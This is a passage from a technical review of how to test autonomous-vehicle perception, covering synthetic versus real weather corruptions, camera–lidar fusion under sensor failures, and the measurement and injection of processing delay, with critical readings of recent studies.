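| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Their conclusion from the average, that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, is too generous for a safety test. A correlation shows whether the same networks do well on both sets, but not how accurate any of them would be in real fog. Networks that are good in general tend to do well on both, which raises the correlation whether or not the filters are realistic. For fog, the synthetic scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real ones (0.35 squared), and synthetic frost predicts the real fog results better than synthetic fog does. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness filter makes images lighter.

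Artificial fog that looks more realistic to people does not necessarily train better detectors. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of artificial fog images, and the participants chose the new method's image over an older method's 93% of the time. But when Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on fog from each method, using the same distance estimates for both, the results on real fog did not differ significantly.

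The effect of weather is hard to isolate in real recordings because the traffic, the roads and often the sensor change as well. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing 74 snowy lidar recordings with clear ones from the same vehicle and the same period. Most pairs come from the same roads, but 21 of the snowy recordings had no close match. A car detector trained on the clear recordings scored 73.5 in clear weather and 64.2 in snow. Training on snowy recordings raised the score in snow to 67.4, recovering about a third of the loss. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from information that never reached the sensor.

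Without such pairing, the effect of snow can look far larger. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), car detectors trained on clear recordings from the KITTI dataset scored 6.8 to 18.4 on the same Canadian snow data, while those trained on that data scored 47.9 to 56.9. In its table, the paper attributes the low scores to poor generalisation to snow, but KITTI was also recorded in another country, with a lidar that has twice as many beams. When Tang and colleagues kept the lidar and the region the same, training on clear rather than snowy data made a difference of only about three points, so most of the gap is probably not due to snow.

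Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, sorted two sets of real snowy lidar recordings by the amount of falling snow and found that car detection improved as the snow got heavier. Falling snow did reduce detection in the more severe set, where filtering out the flakes raised the average score by 6.7%. But cars in heavier snow also returned more laser points, which had a larger effect. Yang and Bos suggest that snow on a car makes it larger and scatters light back from surfaces that would otherwise reflect it away.

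This explanation is plausible but not settled. Tang and colleagues found almost the same number of points per car in their snowy and clear recordings, although snow-covered cars should have returned more. Recordings with heavy snow may also differ in other ways, such as how cars were parked. The findings cover only cars and may not apply to pedestrians, who don't collect a thick layer of snow. Still, a simulator that adds falling snow but no lying snow would miss any such effect. A tester who sorted real recordings only by snowfall could conclude that the detector copes well with snow.

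Testers can at least check that their severity levels lie within the range of real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, requires each level of artificial rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather images on selected measures of appearance. *CrowdCC* acknowledges that this doesn't show whether networks would rank in the same order in real weather.

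### Training on the test corruption

A developer can improve a benchmark score by training the network on the same corruption that the benchmark uses. When Panwar and colleagues trained their camera detector on simulated fog, its score at 50 m visibility rose from 0.272 to 0.647. At 100 m it reached 0.716, higher than the detector trained on clear images scored in clear weather. They suggest that moderate fog hides the distracting background while leaving the labelled vehicles visible. But the same formula generated the fog in the training and test images, at the same densities, so the detector may partly have learned how that simulated fog looks.

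Mohamed and Huang tested whether such a gain carries over to real fog. They trained detectors on about 270,000 images, either clear or with artificial fog, and the fog-trained detectors did better in artificial fog. They lost that advantage on 1,140 real foggy images, where the clear-trained detector scored 0.065 mAP, the one trained on a single fog density 0.063 and the one trained on mixed densities 0.059. All three scores are very low, probably because the real images came from a different region and camera, so the test can't rule out a benefit when training and test images are more alike.

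Training on artificial fog before real fog did not clearly help either. A detector trained only on real fog images at this stage scored 0.255. Detectors trained first on the new artificial fog scored 0.245 and 0.249 with the normal training settings. A tenfold higher learning rate, which makes the network change more with each training step, raised these scores to 0.257 and 0.261. But Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the test images, and the 0.255 comes from the normal rate, so the small advantage may not be real.

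A tester should ask which corruptions the developer used in training, including any that the training software adds automatically. The test should include types of corruption absent from training, made with different software. If the developer trained on simulated fog, a good score in the same simulator is weak evidence of performance in real fog, so the tester needs recordings of real fog that the developer has not used.

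## Testing sensor fusion when one sensor fails or misleads

Many vehicles combine several kinds of sensor so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. Whether this works depends on how the software combines them. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested BEVFusion, a detector that uses six cameras and a lidar. It scored 66.9 mAP with all sensors working and 0.0 when the lidar delivered no data, even though all six cameras still worked. A detector built for cameras alone scored 32.6 on the same data.

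### How camera and lidar data share a map

BEVFusion and many similar detectors combine camera and lidar data in a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, an overhead grid of the ground around the car. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the sensors found there. A lidar point has a position, so its features go into the matching cell. A camera pixel has only a direction, so the network estimates how likely each distance is and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight. If it estimates a 60% chance that a pedestrian is 20 m away and a 40% chance that they are 22 m away, the two cells receive the features in that proportion. The network then stacks the camera map on the lidar map, and further layers merge them and produce the boxes that mark detected objects.

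A network trained this way tends to rely mainly on the lidar. Lidar positions are accurate from the start of training, so the network can reduce its error quickly by using them, which leaves little error to train it to place objects by camera. Researchers call this modality dominance. Some detectors also use lidar distances to place the camera features, so losing the lidar corrupts the camera map too. BEVFusion depended much less on its cameras and still scored 56.2 without them.

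Removing one sensor at random during training, with no other remedy, raised BEVFusion's score without lidar only to 12.1 and lowered its score with all sensors working from 66.9 to 56.1.

### Missing, partly blind and misleading sensors

Testers need to examine complete and partial loss of a sensor's data separately. In a missing-sensor test, they remove all data from one sensor. The software can easily detect this because the messages stop or arrive empty. In a partial test, they remove some of the data, for example by covering part of a lens or deleting the lidar returns from one sector. The remaining data are still correct, so the software should discount the sensor only in the area where data are missing.

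In a misleading-sensor test, the sensor delivers a normal amount of plausible but wrong data. Suppose a bump tilts the lidar by one degree. Complete scans still arrive on time, but a flat road 50 m ahead appears almost 0.9 m too high or too low. The scans would pass checks of timestamps, message rate, point count, point density and coverage. Comparing the lidar with a camera may reveal a disagreement, but not which of the two is wrong. Misleading data are therefore the hardest to handle. A check against something known independently, such as the height of the road just ahead of the car, is more likely to identify the faulty sensor.

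In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected such faults into Baidu Apollo, a publicly available driving system that combines cameras and lidar. They ran 100 simulated scenarios per fault and counted those in which the fault caused a safety violation that didn't occur without it. On average, a tilted lidar caused violations in 95 scenarios, a displaced lidar in 90.6, and a lidar that had lost some of its beams in 60.8. A tilted camera caused violations in only 0.6, which suggests that Apollo takes its positions mainly from the lidar.

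These figures describe near-worst cases, because a search algorithm adjusted each fault to cause as much trouble as possible. Tian and colleagues also count failing to reach the destination as a violation, so a car that noticed the fault and stopped safely would fail the test. They then recreated some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, violations recurred in 82% of the selected tilted-lidar cases and 60% of the covered-lens cases.

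Misleading data can be worse than no data. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested MoME, a detector designed to cope with sensor failures by choosing between camera, lidar and combined processing for each possible object. It scored 71.2 mAP on clean data, 42.4 with no lidar and 10.8 under simulated lidar crosstalk, so switching the lidar off would have nearly quadrupled its score under crosstalk. However, *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that another detector kept at least 99% of its score under crosstalk, so the collapse may come from MoME's design or from the way Thai and colleagues simulated the interference.

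### How Grace-BEV keeps a camera fallback

Zhang and colleagues developed Grace-BEV, an addition to detectors such as BEVFusion, to preserve what the cameras can do alone. It builds two camera maps. Map A uses lidar distances to place the camera features, while map B uses only the images. A small network called a gate looks at the average and maximum values of the lidar features and returns a number α between 0 and 1. The combined camera map is

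*F = α·A + (1 − α)·B*

The average α fell from 0.81 with clean data to about 0.49 with no lidar, so the gate shifts weight towards the camera map that doesn't need lidar. However, α doesn't measure how reliable the lidar is. The raw lidar features enter separately at the next stage, where another set of weights can strengthen or weaken each feature in each cell.

The order of training matters. Zhang and colleagues first trained the camera-only part, then trained the gate and the merging layers while randomly removing a sensor in half of the examples, and finally fine-tuned everything together. When tested without lidar, the system scored 32.8 with this training, but only 5.2 if lidar had never been removed during training.

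For a test of partial blindness, they deleted the lidar returns from one, two or three regions containing labelled objects. The table gives these results along with those for other failures, all in mAP:

| Condition | BEVFusion | With Grace-BEV | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 68.3 | 1.4 |
| Lidar lost in one region | 62.8 | 66.7 | 3.9 |
| Lidar lost in two regions | 57.6 | 63.9 | 6.3 |
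| Lidar lost in three regions | 50.9 | 59.8 | 8.9 |
| Lidar reduced to four beams | 41.2 | 46.9 | 5.7 |
| Lidar limited to 120° | 20.2 | 41.1 | 20.9 |
| No lidar | 0.0 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 63.6 | 7.4 |

Grace-BEV's lead grew from 3.9 to 8.9 points because BEVFusion deteriorated faster. With three regions missing, BEVFusion had lost 16.0 points from its clean score and Grace-BEV 8.5. BEVFusion gained little from its cameras outside the lidar's coverage. When the lidar was limited to 120°, BEVFusion's score was about 30% of its clean one, roughly what you would expect if it found almost nothing outside the third of the circle that the lidar still covered.

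Grace-BEV adds only 0.05 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor, but it is not the most robust detector in the comparison. Without lidar it scored 32.8, while MEFormer, a larger network, scored 41.0. Grace-BEV's score was also less than half its score with clean inputs and about the same as the camera-only detector's. Grace-BEV keeps the fallback usable, but a car that has lost its lidar would still have to drive much more cautiously.

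Zhang and colleagues also replaced the gate with simple rules based on the number, density or coverage of lidar points. Over five kinds of failure, these rules averaged 44.6 to 45.1 mAP, compared with 48.9 for the gate. An empty lidar scan is the same in every frame, so the gate should return an α of about 0.49 each time, and fixing α at 0.5 should change very little. Yet doing so lowered the score without lidar from 32.8 to 24.1. Because of this discrepancy, the results are better evidence for the detector as a whole than for the gate.

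Another limit, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gate sets one α for the entire map. It therefore can't give more weight to map A ahead of the car and more to map B in a blocked sector to the left. Only the later weights can vary by location. All the weather in the study was simulated.

### Repairing features before fusion

Thai and colleagues leave the finished detector unchanged and add small correction networks at the points where the merging layers read the camera and lidar features. For the camera, the corrected features are

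*C′ = C + γ·R(C)*

where *C* stands for the original features, *R(C)* for the correction and *γ* for its strength. Because γ starts at zero, the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training on corrupted data then adjusts only the correction networks, so that the detector finds more objects.

On KITTI-C, the average precision for cars across 20 corruptions at five severity levels rose from 73.7 to 77.0, while the clean score stayed at about 86. Most of the gain came from the weather corruptions. The score rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. But the corrections had been trained on artificial image corruptions, so some of this gain may not carry over to real weather.

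The benefit was much smaller for MoME. Its average score over 21 corruptions rose from 62.2 to 63.2, and only 11 of the 21 scores improved. Under crosstalk, its score rose from 10.8 to 16.3, still far below the 42.4 it reached with no lidar. The method lowered that no-lidar score slightly, to 42.1, because it can only correct data that still contain some useful evidence. Accuracy on clean data also fell by half a point, so a developer who adds such a repair to an approved detector has to repeat the ordinary tests.

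### Why published scores can't be ranked together

Thai and colleagues warn that studies differ in their corruption recipes, severity levels, trained networks and scoring software. They use published results only as context and base their claims on detectors they ran themselves on the same data.

Their warning applies to their own table and Zhang's. Both give snow results for the same BEVFusion design on nuScenes-C, the companion to KITTI-C. The average snow score over five severity levels is 62.8 in the published figures that Thai and colleagues quote and 28.8 in Zhang's. Fog is worse than snow in those quoted figures, with a score of 54.1, but snow is worse in Zhang's, where the fog score is 60.0. Zhang and colleagues corrupted camera and lidar together and added false lidar points in snow, which may explain part of the gap in the snow scores. A developer choosing between two detectors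 therefore has to run both on the same corrupted files.

Benchmarks also cover different failures. nuScenes-R removes sensors or parts of their data. MultiCorrupt has ten kinds of degradation, and *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses it to test a fusion module for missing and corrupted sensors. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that bad weather can affect cameras and lidar at once, and applies snow, fog and motion blur to both at the same severity level.

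Applying the same severity level to camera and lidar data doesn't guarantee that both represent the same weather, because a given fog weakens a lidar return more than it reduces the contrast in a camera image. A tester should choose the visibility first and calculate both effects from it.

### From detection scores to driving

An error in a detector's output may or may not affect the driving. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, tested the effect on driving in closed loop, on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. Their network plans the car's path from camera and lidar data. It estimates how unreliable each part of the data is, then uses these estimates to give damaged areas less weight and to shift weight between the sensors.

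The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. The results averaged over three runs were:

| System | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor used alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | Not tested |
| Fusion with fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser, an established fusion network | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
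| Tao and colleagues' network | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Adding a clean sensor to a corrupted one did not measurably improve scores when the weights were fixed and equal. The scores were slightly lower than with the corrupted sensor alone, but the differences were well within the variation between runs. The new network did better than TransFuser in all three conditions, though its scores were low. Even with only one sensor corrupted, infractions cut the new network's score roughly in half.

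The comparison somewhat favours the new network, which was trained on corruptions from the same catalogue as the test corruptions, although the routes and random settings differed. The comparison also includes no runs with clean sensors, so it can't show how much performance each system lost to the corruptions.

The network's reliability estimate barely responds to some misleading data. Its measure of uncertainty rose to 58 times the clean value when the lidar signal was lost, but only to 1.1 times when the camera's colours shifted. That colour shift was mild, but Tian and colleagues found that this kind of fault can be dangerous. Apollo mistook a green traffic light for red when the camera image had a reddish tint, and a yellow light for green when it had a yellowish tint. A second sensor provides redundancy only for tasks it can perform itself, so lidar can't correct these errors because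 it doesn't measure colour.

### Do more sensors protect or confuse?

In 2021, Tesla removed radar from its US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars, and it relies on cameras instead. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, reasoned that radar has poor vertical resolution, so a manhole cover or an overpass can look like an obstacle and make the car brake unnecessarily (InsideEVs). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, extended the argument to lidar in a post quoted by Electrek (2025): "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He concluded that this ambiguity increases risk. Cameras are also cheaper than lidar, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes.

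Waymo takes the opposite position in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), arguing that cameras, lidar and radar have different strengths and so can cover each other's weaknesses. According to Electrek (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov accepts that cameras alone can support a good driver-assistance system, but disputes that they are enough to remove the driver.

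The experiments support part of Tesla's argument. MoME's result under crosstalk and Apollo's tilted lidar show that conflicting data can do harm. BEVFusion also scored lower than a lidar-only detector at the three heaviest of Zhang's five snow levels, for example 7.0 against 11.9 at the fourth level.

The same experiments are evidence against removing the extra sensors. Zhang and colleagues tested weather or lighting conditions at different severities, 25 combinations in all. BEVFusion beat the lidar-only detector in 22 of them and a camera-only detector in all 25. At the darkest night level, the camera-only detector scored 2.0 and BEVFusion scored 62.1. BEVFusion's performance collapsed without lidar because it depended on lidar, not because its sensors conflicted, and Grace-BEV shows that different training and a small addition to the network can prevent this. With lidar, the car could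 also use disagreement between the sensors as a warning that the camera image is misleading.

These results can't show whether Tesla's cameras are good enough, because the camera-only detector was a research network trained on a public dataset. Waymo's mileage can't settle the question either, because it reflects the whole vehicle, including detailed maps, and doesn't isolate the contribution of lidar. Musk's claim in the same post that sensor conflict keeps Waymo's cars off highways was wrong. Futurism noted that Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024, and Waymo (2026) describes an expanding network of freeways.

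On balance, the evidence favours using several sensors, but only if the developer trains and tests the fusion for sensor failures. In *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, Weißenberg (2026) reports that neither camera-only nor multi-sensor vehicles reliably recognise unusual situations.

### A test matrix with common causes

One sensor can make up for another's failure only if they fail at different times. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss a pedestrian in 1% of encounters. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But suppose heavy spray from lorries is present in 1% of encounters, and in that spray each sensor independently misses half the pedestrians. Each sensor's overall miss rate can still be 1%, but all three miss the same pedestrian about once in 800 encounters.

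The following matrix is a starting point for a vehicle with all three sensors. The values are illustrative.

| Test | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar missing | Clean | No data | Clean | Is the result at least as good as that of a system built without lidar? |
| Camera missing | No data | Clean | Clean | Does the car stop relying on traffic-light detection? |
| Lidar partly blind | Clean | No returns from a 60° sector | Clean | Does the system still find pedestrians in that sector? |
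| Lidar misleading | Clean | Tilted by 1° | Clean | Does any check notice, and how soon? |
| Camera misleading | Red or yellow tint | Clean | Clean | Does the car misread traffic lights? |
| Radar misleading | Clean | Clean | Ghost vehicle ahead | Does the car brake for nothing? |
| Lorry spray | Drops and haze | False near returns, weak distant ones | Water on the cover | From what distance does the system detect a pedestrian? |
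| Strong light | Overexposed | Shorter range, fewer points | Clean | Does the car slow down? |
| Fog, 60 m visibility | Low contrast | Weak returns | Almost clean | Does the system detect a pedestrian from 40 m? |
| Bent roof mount | Turned by 2° | Turned by 2° | Clean, in the bumper | Does the system wrongly trust the two sensors that agree? |

Majority voting, the obvious answer to Musk's question, would fail with the bent mount. The camera and lidar agree because they share the same error, so the vote would reject the only correct sensor.

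Tian and colleagues found that strong light on both the camera and lidar was especially harmful. When they shone a powerful torch at the sensors on their real vehicle, an average of 92% of the selected violations recurred. The fusion experiments by Tian, Zhang, Thai and Tao all used cameras and lidar without radar, so developers have little published evidence to use in place of the radar tests in this matrix.

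Each test needs several severity levels, including mild ones, because a slightly wrong sensor may pass checks that would catch a badly damaged one. The tester should also run each sensor alone on the same data. If the combined system does worse than its best single sensor, the fusion is at fault. If every sensor fails, as in heavy spray, better fusion can't detect a pedestrian, and the car has to slow down. A separate set of runs should add a timing offset between the sensors.

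## Measuring and testing the effects of delay

A timing offset between two sensors is one way a car can end up acting on outdated information. The perception system may also detect a pedestrian correctly but deliver the result too late for the brakes to prevent a collision. A tester needs to know how old the data are when the car acts on them, and how much extra delay the car can tolerate.

### From extra delay to impact speed

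Suppose a car would stop just short of a pedestrian if its system responded on time. An extra delay of Δt lets the car travel a further *v·Δt* before it brakes, so when it reaches the pedestrian it still needs that distance to stop. Its speed at that moment is

*v_impact = √(2·a·v·Δt)*

where *v* is the initial speed and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and 6 m/s², an extra 0.3 s leads to an impact at about 25 km/h. Because of the square root, the first few hundredths of a second matter most. An extra 0.05 s already gives an impact at 10 km/h, and 0.1 s gives 15 km/h. The formula applies up to a delay of *v/(2a)*, or 1.16 s here, beyond which the car hits the pedestrian before it starts to brake.

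A car often has distance to spare. If the system detects the pedestrian 10 m earlier than necessary, the car can still stop in time at this speed with about 0.7 s of extra delay.

### Where the time goes

The following table divides the 0.5 s response time from the earlier stopping-distance example into stages. The individual values are illustrative.

| Stage | What takes time | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
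|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The image sensor collects light | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
| Transfer | The camera reads out, processes and sends the image | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Inference | The network computes its boxes | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Tracking | Software links boxes over time and merges sensors | 60 ms | 0.8 m |
| Planning | Software predicts movements and chooses to brake | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Actuation | Brake pressure builds up | 200 ms | 2.8 m |

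Developers often quote only the inference time, which can be a small part of the total delay. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a roadside camera system that warns pedestrians of approaching cyclists. Its detection, tracking and decision software takes 30 ms per frame. Turkcan estimates that the camera's readout, transfer and buffering normally add 50 to 100 ms, and up to 200 ms in bad cases. A timer started when the image reached the software would leave out more than half of the delay.

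*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) reports an average measured time of 296 ms from camera exposure to finished plan on a production driving computer for cars, with a standard deviation of 15 ms. In a car with a total response time of 0.5 s, that would leave about 0.2 s for the brakes.

Some of the delay comes from waiting between stages. In an earlier version of the same system, the program that merges the sensor data ran once every 100 ms. An input that just missed one cycle waited for the next, so the worst-case latency was the normal latency plus a full cycle. Saito and colleagues changed the program to start as soon as all inputs with the same exposure time arrive.

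### Age, jitter and clock errors

The age of data is the time between exposure and the software's use of the data. It can exceed the latency. If results arrive every 100 ms with a latency of 300 ms, each one is 300 ms old on arrival and almost 400 ms old just before the next replaces it.

Jitter is variation in latency from frame to frame. Suppose a camera takes two frames 100 ms apart, but they reach the tracker 150 ms apart. A car that moved 1 m between the frames was travelling at 10 m/s, but a tracker that uses arrival times calculates 6.7 m/s.

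A dropped frame is one that the system never processes. Reordered frames arrive in the wrong sequence, which can make a pedestrian seem to step backwards. A tracker that sorts frames by exposure time can avoid this error.

Clock offset is the difference in time between the clocks of two devices. An uncorrected offset can make one moving object appear in two places, like the cyclist in the earlier example. It also distorts latency measurements. If the camera's clock is 50 ms ahead of the computer's, a true latency of 300 ms is measured as 250 ms.

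Saito and colleagues prevent timing offsets between sensors by triggering the cameras and the lidar from a common time reference. When they ran the system without this shared trigger, the network that combines the sensor data started later, and the delay spread to the programs after it. Some of those programs ran too long, and others stopped before finishing.

### Why the slowest frames matter

If 99 frames take 200 ms each to process and one takes 1,200 ms, the mean is only 210 ms. But if a pedestrian steps out just before the slow frame, the car responds a second later than usual.

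The average latency of 296 ms on the production computer is well within its budget of 350 ms. If the latencies followed a normal distribution, about one frame in 6,000 would exceed the budget, or one every ten minutes at ten frames a second. Real latencies often have more extreme values than a normal distribution. Saito and colleagues measured latency in stationary, predefined scenarios and expect more variation when there are many objects and lanes to process. They do not give a guaranteed upper limit.

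Many detectors slow down in crowded scenes because the network proposes more overlapping boxes, which a later step compares in pairs to remove duplicates. Increasing the number of boxes from 100 to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500. Detection therefore tends to be slowest when the most people are at risk of being hit.

*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in Apollo, the driving system from the earlier fault-injection tests, and in Autoware, another publicly available system. In a sample of driving recordings, Apollo took an average of 116 ms for lidar detection, 8 ms for camera detection and 4 ms to merge the two. The lidar delivered a scan every 50 ms, so Apollo dropped 52.7% of the scans. A straight line fitted to the full dataset puts lidar detection time at about 101 ms plus 0.8 ms for each detected object, or about 140 ms for 50 objects.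 Apollo found more than 50 objects in less than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 scans, so the dataset's average is a poor guide to the delay on a crowded street.

Pham and colleagues altered the lidar recordings to create harder tests. They copied objects to positions about 3 m away, added stray points beside objects or moved objects closer together. Extra objects slowed the type of detector used in Autoware by 11.5 ms on average but had almost no effect on the type used in Apollo. The Apollo type was more sensitive to stray points. A stress test for one detector may therefore miss the weakness of another.

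Pham and colleagues also ran Autoware in a simulator. At first, the car changed lanes and reached its destination in 30 seconds. After they added four vehicles to the adjacent lane, it stopped and never moved again. The share of scans that took more than 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%, although detection accuracy stayed about the same. They explain that dropped scans made the tracker lose objects and then treat them as new. Because these objects had no history, their predicted paths were poor, and the car kept replanning.

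That explanation needs more evidence. The tracker drops an object only after more than a second without a detection, or about ten missed scans in a row at ten scans a second. In the tests on recordings, the detectors never missed more than two scans in a row. The added vehicles could also have affected the car's decision directly. Running the same scene on a faster computer would show whether delay was the cause. All the measurements come from a desktop computer, so the absolute times don't apply to a vehicle.

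### A procedure for measuring and injecting delay

The first step is to record the time at the middle of each exposure and pass it unchanged through every program. In the earlier version of Saito's system, the merging program replaced the exposure time with its own timestamp, so later programs could not calculate the age of the data. To check the total delay from camera to brakes independently, a tester can switch on a light in front of the camera, have the software brake when it detects the light, and record both the light and the brake pressure with one external clock.

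The tester then measures latency on the computer the car will use, at operating temperature and with all other programs running. Each of the two main chips in Saito's system runs more than 50 software components, which compete for processing time and memory. The recordings should include the most crowded scenes within the operational design domain.

The report should give the median delay, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the maximum, and the longest run of consecutive late frames. At ten frames a second, a frame slower than the 99.9th percentile occurs about every 100 seconds.

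Next, the tester injects delay. A fixed delay shows how the car performs when its data are always late. Random delays should follow the measured distribution and include runs of consecutive late frames, because independent delays rarely produce the long gaps that make a tracker lose an object. Delaying the sensor messages while keeping their original timestamps is harder than delaying only the final steering or braking command, but it also tests the tracker and the sensor fusion.

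The tester increases the delay until the car fails, for example by hitting something or leaving its lane, and then repeats the runs in smaller steps around that point. Turkcan varied the camera delay from 0 to 500 ms in one-frame steps of 33 ms over 24 scripted encounters. The safety margin is the gap between the car's longest measured latencies and the delay at which it fails.

Finally, the tester checks that the system rejects stale data, by sending it:

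- a frame with an old timestamp, which the software should discard;
- two frames in the wrong order;
- an old image with a new timestamp, which an age check cannot catch, although a separate check could notice that the picture stays the same while the wheels turn.

Setting the age limit requires care because a strict limit discards useful data. If Saito's system rejected every plan based on an image more than 300 ms old, it would lose about 40% of its plans, assuming image ages are normally distributed.

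### What delay does to a simulated drive

Delay affects steering as well as braking. A car that drifts to the right steers left, but if its information is old, it keeps steering left after it has returned to the middle of the lane, so it overshoots and has to correct in the other direction. In a simplified model, the car corrects its position at a speed of *k* times the offset it measured *L* seconds ago, and the swings die out only if *k·L* is less than π/2. With *k* = 5 per second, the limit is a delay of 0.31 s. Halving *k* doubles the limit, but the car then takes longer to return to the middle. Performance can therefore collapse once the delay passes a limit that depends on the controller.

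In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) found that driving performance in the CARLA simulator dropped sharply between delays of 100 ms and 200 ms. Their network turns the images from one camera directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed 92% to 100% of its runs, depending on the version of the network. At 200 ms, it completed at most 8% and collided in at least 83%. Each setting had only 12 runs, so 8% means one completed run, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

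The cause is less certain because, for delays of 100 ms or more, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay. At 200 ms, the car received five new commands a second instead of the usual 20, so the experiment can't separate the effect of old data from that of infrequent commands.

In *Beyond Planning* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues help to separate the two. They ran a driving network called DIVA in CARLA with a constant perception latency of 0.1 s and reduced how often perception ran. When the car held each command until the next perception result, its driving score collapsed at five results a second. The score hardly changed when a small, fast part of the network recalculated the commands 20 times a second, using the car's current speed and the last planned route, adjusted for how far the car had since moved and turned. A conventional controller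 that adjusted the route in the same way also stayed close to its normal score. Infrequent commands may therefore explain much of the collapse in Weng and Yun's experiment.

The adjustment accounts only for the car's own movement, so a pedestrian who steps out between two perception results goes undetected until the next one. Only four of the 52 routes in this test focused on emergency braking, so a stable average score does not show that slow perception is safe around pedestrians.

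In November, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, tested a different network with longer delays. They used Bench2Drive, a set of driving tasks in CARLA, and let each command take effect only after the delay, while the traffic kept moving. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, as in the fusion tests described earlier. The results averaged over three runs were:

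| Injected delay | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

With a 500 ms delay, the car kept 63% of its original driving score but only 30% of its original success rate, so the score alone makes the loss look smaller. The top row follows the benchmark's standard rules, under which the simulated world pauses while the network computes. SWIFT takes 110 ms for each decision, so 75.6 is a more realistic score than the 80.3 in the paper's summary.

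SWIFT still worked to some extent with a delay of 500 ms, while Weng and Yun's car failed at 200 ms. One likely reason is that SWIFT uses earlier images and plans a path several steps ahead, whereas Weng and Yun's network produces a command for a single moment. The routes, traffic and measures of success also differed. Neither result gives a limit for real cars. A slow shuttle may tolerate a delay that would be dangerous on a motorway, so developers have to find the limit for their own vehicle at its highest permitted speed.

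### Scoring an answer when it arrives

An ordinary benchmark compares a detector's boxes with the image it processed, however long the processing took. Streaming evaluation, which Mengtian Li, Yu-Xiong Wang and Deva Ramanan proposed in 2020, compares the latest finished boxes at each moment with the objects' positions at that moment, so a slow detector loses points for outdated boxes.

Suppose a pedestrian 0.5 m wide crosses the road at 1.5 m/s. A detector takes 200 ms to draw a box that fits the pedestrian in the image perfectly, but by then the pedestrian has moved 0.3 m. The box and the pedestrian now share 0.2 m out of a combined width of 0.8 m, an overlap of 25%. Many benchmarks require 50%, so this result would count as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection. With a detector that takes 100 ms, the overlap is 54% and the box counts as correct. A fast detector can therefore score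 higher than a slower one that is more accurate on still images.

*DrivingBench* (2026) applies the same principle to a real car. General-purpose AI models that interpret images drive a Toyota Corolla, which keeps following its last command while the model computes the next. The fastest model, Astra, took a median of 4.9 s to issue a movement command, and the slowest, Fable, took 22.2 s. With Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 m between the capture of an image and the command based on it. Waiting at a standstill avoided this problem but made steering slower, because the steering turned the wheels only once the car was rolling. These models are far slower than a vehicle's own perception system, but the test includes delays that an ordinary benchmark would leave out.

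*DriveStreamBench* (2026) tests whether a model gives a requested warning within a set time window in a driving video. The benchmark times the warning by its position in the video, so a tester has to add the computing time to find when a driver would receive it.

### Reducing delay or predicting across it

One way to reduce delay is to process smaller images when the scene allows it. Weng and Yun found that reducing the image size to 75% had little effect on lane keeping but made the car run more red lights, because traffic lights are small. They then used full-size images only near traffic lights, which in one comparison cut red-light violations from 42 to 15. The network got the locations of the lights from the simulator, but on the road a detailed map could provide them.

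Another remedy is to predict where objects are now. The simplest prediction assumes constant velocity:

*p_now = p_old + v·δ*

where *δ* is the age of the data. Turkcan also tried adding the object's acceleration, with a term of ½*aδ*², but this made the results worse because it amplified noise.

Correcting a predicted position for estimated acceleration can add more error than it removes. Suppose software estimates a cyclist's acceleration from three positions taken 0.13 s apart, each with a typical error of 5 cm. The error in the acceleration is then about 7 m/s², which shifts a prediction 0.3 s ahead by about 0.3 m. If the cyclist is braking at 2 m/s², ignoring the acceleration would cause an error of only 0.09 m.

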